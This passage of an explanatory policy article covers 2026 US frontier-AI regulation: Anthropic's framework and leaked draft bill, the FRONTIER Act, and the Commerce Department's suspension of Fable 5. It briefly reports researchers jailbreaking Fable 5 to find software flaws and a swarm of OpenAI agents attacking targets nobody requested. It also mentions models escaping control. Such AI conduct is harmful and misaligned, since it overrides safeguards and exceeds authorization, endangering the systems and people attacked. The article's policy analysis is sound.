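| Audits | No change to the bill's yearly audits | None | Regular published reviews by an independent evaluator |
| Liability | Shared liability if a deficient protocol materially contributes to a catastrophe | Not mentioned | No new liability, but no protection from existing law either |
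| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | No duty to report | 15 days |
| Preemption | Federal law preferable, with state laws as a backstop (stated in October 2024) | Not mentioned | Only by a federal law at least as strong as the framework, and only for the functions it covers |

The largest changes are in the first three rows. In 2024, Anthropic opposed a new regulator partly because it doubted the agency could choose good standards. Anthropic addresses this doubt in the framework by leaving the judgment about risk mostly to evaluators, although it hopes a government agency will one day be able to do their work.

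Anthropic took a firmer position on preemption than before, arguing that Congress should not preempt state law unless it passed a law as strong as the framework. Even then, under Anthropic's proposal, states would keep their power over subjects such as child safety, and injured people could still sue under state law. According to The Next Web, Congress was then negotiating a deal to displace state AI laws in return for rules on online safety.

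This condition protects state rules less on incident reporting. New York and Illinois had set a 72-hour deadline, so a federal law that copied Anthropic's 15-day deadline could meet the condition and still replace a stricter state rule.

### First reactions

Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. It also predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance.

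Yao Xu and Guo Borui made that accusation within days, in Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). They argued that compulsory tests would cost Anthropic little, because it had already absorbed much of the cost of testing through the RSP, but would burden start-ups, universities and open-source developers. Their claim about Anthropic's costs is plausible, but their claim about the burden on others overlooks the framework's revenue and spending thresholds, which would exempt nearly all of those groups. The two researchers also thought the proposal would help Anthropic impress investors before it sold shares to the public.

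David Sacks, who objected in August to any AI regulator, also wrote that Amodei considered the most advanced AI "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies considered it "too powerful to centralize". In response to Sacks's related warning about falling behind China, Kahn pointed out that China already had stricter rules than the United States on some subjects, such as labelling AI-generated content.

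Sacks's opinion carried weight with the president. On 21 May, Trump had declined to sign a draft executive order on advanced AI hours before the planned signing, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump signed a milder version on 2 June.

### The executive order of 2 June

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were powerful enough to qualify. Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they shared it with other trusted partners. The order stated that it did not authorize any compulsory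 licensing of new models.

Amodei welcomed the order as a small step and wanted mandatory tests that covered more risks than hacking. Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, criticized it for still letting companies release powerful models (JURIST, *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A writer for Just Security thought the government could not lawfully have gone further without citing an existing law or getting a new one from Congress, and that courts would quickly block any attempt.

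### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected organizations for use in defending computer systems. Three days later, the Commerce Department used existing export controls to bar all foreigners from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone.

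A report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws, prompted the directive. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the concern. It repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It later reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws.

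Before taking stronger action, officials asked Anthropic to hold the models back, and it refused, according to an official quoted by Axios and cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. A company that wants the government to block dangerous models was always likely to disagree with it at some point about how dangerous a model was.

The order would have met none of the three protections in Anthropic's framework. The department did not go to court, no evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe, and GPT-5.5 stayed on the market. Transformer accepted that a licensing system might be necessary but called this one "arbitrary" and "post-hoc". It also noted that the administration's motives were hard to judge because of its feud with Anthropic.

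The case also exposes a weakness in the framework. If the Amazon researchers had found a dangerous jailbreak, an agency limited to the listed grounds would have had to wait for the developer or an evaluator to confirm the risk, and they might not have done so within three days of release. The emergency procedure lets the agency act before a court rules, but it doesn't add grounds for acting.

The department let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and lifted the controls on both models four days later. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also refused harmless requests more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and to provide staff to help test them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked to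 ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

### An unwritten licensing system

OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request on the day Mythos 5 partly returned. The company said in a statement quoted in RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news". The administration approved a broad release in July.

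Critics with quite different politics disliked the lack of rules. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that developers now needed a licence in practice, but that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for one. Saif Khan, a former adviser in the Biden administration, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based" in remarks that PYMNTS quoted. The Brennan Center (2026), which works on civil liberties and the rule of law, described the ban as "chaotic".

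These complaints support Anthropic's view that Congress should define the power to block models. But the framework's protections would bind only the new agency. Another department could still use export controls against a model, as Commerce had done. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* proposed a broader remedy, in which Congress could let the president restrict a model temporarily but would require disclosure and access to the courts, whichever law the government used. Congress might also give itself the power to overrule the decision.

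The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public did not know which models it covered.

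## The leaked draft of a federal bill, October to December 2026

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The company described it as its June framework in legislative form. Many AI safety advocates thought it weaker than a bill already before the House of Representatives, and some argued that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. A month before the leak, Dario Amodei had asked the whole industry to slow down.

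### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies should improve their models' abilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Amodei wanted companies to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and he wanted outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He had called a pause an "extreme position" in 2023, and he still thought it would have made little sense then, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about later dangers. But he now believed that an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

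Amodei gave two reasons for the change. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face hack, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. The hack did little damage, but Amodei feared that in six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

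His plan had three steps. First, each leading developer would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access its employees have. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government support where such agreements were legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and asked governments to require it of other companies.

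Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, according to Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous, but questioned whether the industry should police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei had asked for government involvement at every step, and the draft bill showed more precisely how much power Anthropic was prepared to give the government.

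### What the draft contained

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, summarized Politico's account of the draft. Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

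Independent evaluators would register with the department and periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The bill would preempt some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws.

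According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the draft would also let evaluators certify themselves and bar the Commerce Department from ever setting standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. A judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. States could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim considered the draft's rules on companies' security, models that escape containment and automated AI research an improvement on the rival House bill.

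An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework". That is largely true of its structure, which relies on outside evaluators and the courts. But under the framework's main option, the agency could go to court once a developer or evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards, even if the risk was not imminent. In his June essay, quoted by Axios, Amodei had wanted the government to block models "if they do not meet high standards of safety". The draft's test is closer to Anthropic's position of July 2024, when the company would have let California act against an imminent catastrophic risk but not against a poor safety framework.

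The framework had been more tentative than the essay about the blocking power, so the draft is easier to reconcile with the framework.

### The FRONTIER Act

The rival bill came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. He proposed the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with five cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their duties increase with their size, measured over the previous three years:

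- **All covered developers** publish a report with each new model and report safety incidents.
- **Large developers**, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development, also publish and follow a safety framework. Every year they file a disclosure statement and hire an auditor to check that they have followed the framework.
- **Very large developers**, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, also hire an evaluator to judge whether their safeguards are good enough.

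The yearly audit closely resembles the one in Illinois. The evaluator's task is harder, because it has to decide whether the company has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as levels at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. None of the three state laws contains such a standard. The standard could be lenient, since it allows a very useful model to carry more risk than a less useful one.

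A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, review them every year and license evaluators. Applicants would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry and explain their methods. An evaluator could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out not to be safe enough, but could keep it if it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give evaluators a reason to be strict, which matters because developers choose them. The bill would also protect evaluators from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

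Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident. The theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack. Most violations would carry fines of up to $1 million, and each additional day a violation continued would count as a new one. State attorneys general could ask to receive the reports, and those who did could sue developers themselves.

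The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". On a preliminary judgment, the Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, without advance notice if the danger left no time for it. The order would have to describe the danger and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could request a hearing at the department, but courts could review the order at this stage only on constitutional grounds. The Secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it after finding that the danger remained. A federal court in Washington could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and people who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

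This procedure would be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. They could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as the Commerce Department had done with Anthropic's Fable 5 in June. The Advanced AI Framework had not prohibited this.

The bill would preempt state requirements on disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. In June, Obernolte and Trahan proposed three years of preemption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but the July bill sets no end date. States could not require developers to get outside approval before releasing a model. But on a plain reading, they could still ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models, as New York's legislature voted to do in 2025.

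| Subject | Advanced AI Framework, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Government could rate them and assign the best at random in important cases | Licensed by the Commerce Department | Certify themselves and register with the department |
| Ground for blocking a model | Significant risk of catastrophe despite safeguards, or a failure of disclosure or evaluation | "Present or impending" catastrophic risk | Foreseeable and imminent risk above the damage or casualty threshold |
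| Who decides | A court, though the agency may act first in an emergency | The Secretary of Commerce, with limited court review later | A court, without deference to the department or evaluators |
| Updating the rules | An agency reviews the coverage criteria yearly and may write rules | An official sets and reviews minimum requirements for frameworks | No power to set standards for evaluators or models |
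| State laws | Preempted only by an equally strong federal law, with ambiguity resolved in the states' favour | Disclosure, audit and incident rules preempted | The same subjects, and state power to suspend models |

### A serious risk that is not imminent

Suppose the hypothetical Halvorsen AI has grown large enough to need an evaluator under the FRONTIER Act. The evaluator examines a model that is already on sale and finds that it could help a small group make a biological weapon capable of killing thousands of people. The group would need about a year of laboratory work, and the evaluator knows of nobody trying to make one.

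Under the main option in Anthropic's June framework, this finding would be enough for the agency to go to court. The agency could seek a fine, a ban on further releases until Halvorsen fixed the problem, or, in an extreme case, limits on the model already in use.

Under the leaked draft, the evaluator's 72-hour duty would not apply, because it covers only imminent risks. The Commerce Department could argue in court that a danger a year away was imminent, but it would probably lose, because the evaluator had concluded otherwise and the judge would owe the department no deference. No state could suspend the model instead. If someone later used the weapon, the victims could still sue Halvorsen under state law.

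Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator would report the weakness to the Under Secretary and Halvorsen at the same time and recommend a remedy. Halvorsen would have 14 days to explain what it would do. The evaluator would then have a week to judge the answer. Within 30 days of receiving the report, Halvorsen would have to publish a redacted copy and send its own account to the Under Secretary. The Under Secretary could order another assessment at any time.

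But the bill doesn't clearly make Halvorsen carry out the remedy. The fines for very large developers cover failures to hire an evaluator, give it access, respond, report or publish, but don't list refusing the evaluator's advice. The Under Secretary might solve this by requiring every framework to promise to correct serious weaknesses. If Halvorsen then broke that promise, it would face fines of up to $1 million a day.

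The Secretary might also be able to suspend the model. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm, and an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". The Secretary could argue that the risk is present as soon as the model is on sale, even if no attack is close. Halvorsen would reply that this makes the word "imminent" meaningless. A court reviewing a final order would mainly ask whether the Secretary's reading was lawful and reasonably supported, whereas under Anthropic's draft the court would decide for itself whether the danger was imminent.

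If Halvorsen had only $600 million in annual revenue, as in earlier examples, the FRONTIER Act would not require it to hire an evaluator, and the government might never learn of the danger. Anthropic's June framework would still require an evaluator, so in this respect it is stronger than the FRONTIER Act, which critics preferred to Anthropic's draft.

### The safety advocates' criticism

Hashim thought Anthropic seemed to be putting its business interests ahead of its concern for safety. He considered the timing especially bad because Anthropic's draft was weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's bill, which they had written before the summer's incidents made AI safety a much bigger political issue. Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, also criticized the draft.

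Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Anthropic had foreseen this problem in its June framework and suggested ratings and random assignment as remedies.

Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on auditing AI companies, objected that the draft was too rigid. She argued that if Congress preempted state safety laws, it should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time". In 2024, Anthropic had warned California against locking the industry into poor practices. The draft created a similar danger because it gave the Commerce Department no power to update standards, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

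Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it told judges to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it on the market. The omission may matter less than it seems, since the department would have to prove the danger before a judge weighed anything else, but the statute would still list only one of the two harms for the judge to consider.

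Calvin also thought the draft would probably make a court order restricting a model's development harder to get than it is under existing law. The argument is most convincing for the states, whose courts can sometimes order a company to stop dangerous conduct under general law. The draft would take away that option for catastrophic AI risks. For the federal government, the argument depends on whether the draft's ban on suspensions by other agencies covers export controls, and Anthropic later said it did not.

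Zvi Mowshowitz, who had criticized Anthropic's changes to SB 1047 in 2024, was harsher about the draft. Hashim quoted him as writing that the company was "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone. Hashim agreed that in the draft Anthropic was protecting itself from a "capricious executive branch".

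That motive is easy to understand after June, when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 for 18 days. The FRONTIER Act would let the department suspend a model for more than twice as long before a court could examine the department's evidence. But the Secretary would have to state the reasons and notify Congress within three days.

There is a good case for letting the government act first, because a wrongful suspension costs a company weeks of sales, while a catastrophe may be irreversible. The same reasoning is a weaker argument for preventing judges from reviewing the suspension for 45 days. The emergency order in Anthropic's June framework was a sensible compromise because it would lapse unless a court upheld it. The reports on the October draft describe no such order.

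### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics over the weekend after the leak. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quoted his statement at length. Cimino said that federal policymakers had wanted to see the framework as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared the draft with a few congressional offices. The draft did not contain everything the company wanted. Some ideas, including those in Amodei's September essay, were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into law.

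His largest concession was on state laws. He called the preemption clause "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states kept an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. He maintained that preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like", but added that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any bill that did not limit regulation. Mowshowitz thought this was better than defending the clause but still unacceptable, because the draft was not the "very strong federal standard" that Anthropic had always demanded in return for preemption.

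Cimino defended the role of the courts in blocking models. He wanted a judge to be able to act quickly in an emergency, as with urgent workplace dangers, and thought that such a substantial power needed protection against abuse. But he accepted that the standard must not be so strict that the government could never use the power when needed. He also said that the draft would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers.

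Mowshowitz rejected the comparison with workplaces because their dangers are ordinary and a mistake there does not threaten everyone. He wanted the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards. He wrote that the government was already doing this, as the Fable 5 case had shown, but in a "terrible ad hoc fashion". He thought a formal power followed by a quick challenge in court would be better. He took the risk of abuse seriously, but thought Anthropic had put its business interests first.

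Cimino defended the $1 billion and 50-person thresholds by pointing out that they came directly from California law, although he thought it was probably time to reconsider them. California's SB 53 does use the same figures, but it uses them to help define the risks that a company must describe in its safety framework. The draft uses them to determine when the government may stop a model, and it also requires the danger to be imminent. The FRONTIER Act sets the same conditions for an emergency order, so this criticism applies to both bills. But when a risk doesn't meet those conditions, the FRONTIER Act gives officials more options, as the Halvorsen example shows.

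The word "imminent" matters because Amodei warned of a danger from a swarm of agents that he forecast to be six to twelve months away. Even a judge who fully believed him might not call that imminent.

### Congress and Amodei's second essay

The draft's preemption clause was already dividing Democrats in Congress, according to *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), a newsletter that summarized Politico's report. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, citing Punchbowl's unnamed sources, reports that the three senators were close to proposing a bill on advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic delayed it. Anthropic reportedly wanted the bill to require companies to publicly disclose the risks from their systems, and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to obtain injunctions.

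If the report is accurate, Anthropic was asking the senators to strengthen the bill on disclosure and weaken it on enforcement. Its objection to the injunction power fits the critics' reading of the leaked draft and may also reflect the company's experience in June.

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay, which went well beyond the leaked draft. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed that legislation should include five elements:

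- risk assessment requirements
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators, with the kind of access he had proposed in September
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would build ever better successors
- measures to pace the development of the most advanced AI

The last three were not part of the June framework. Amodei noted that Anthropic had been working with embedded evaluators since September, and that a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the whole industry. He also announced voluntary first steps towards following his own proposals, much as the company had once offered the RSP as a prototype for regulation.

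Amodei called the five elements "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation", so there was not yet new statutory text to replace the draft. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in National Review the next day, Terry (2026) reported that Amodei was again asking the government to impose his own rules on every leading developer. The magazine described the reception outside Anthropic as "chilly".
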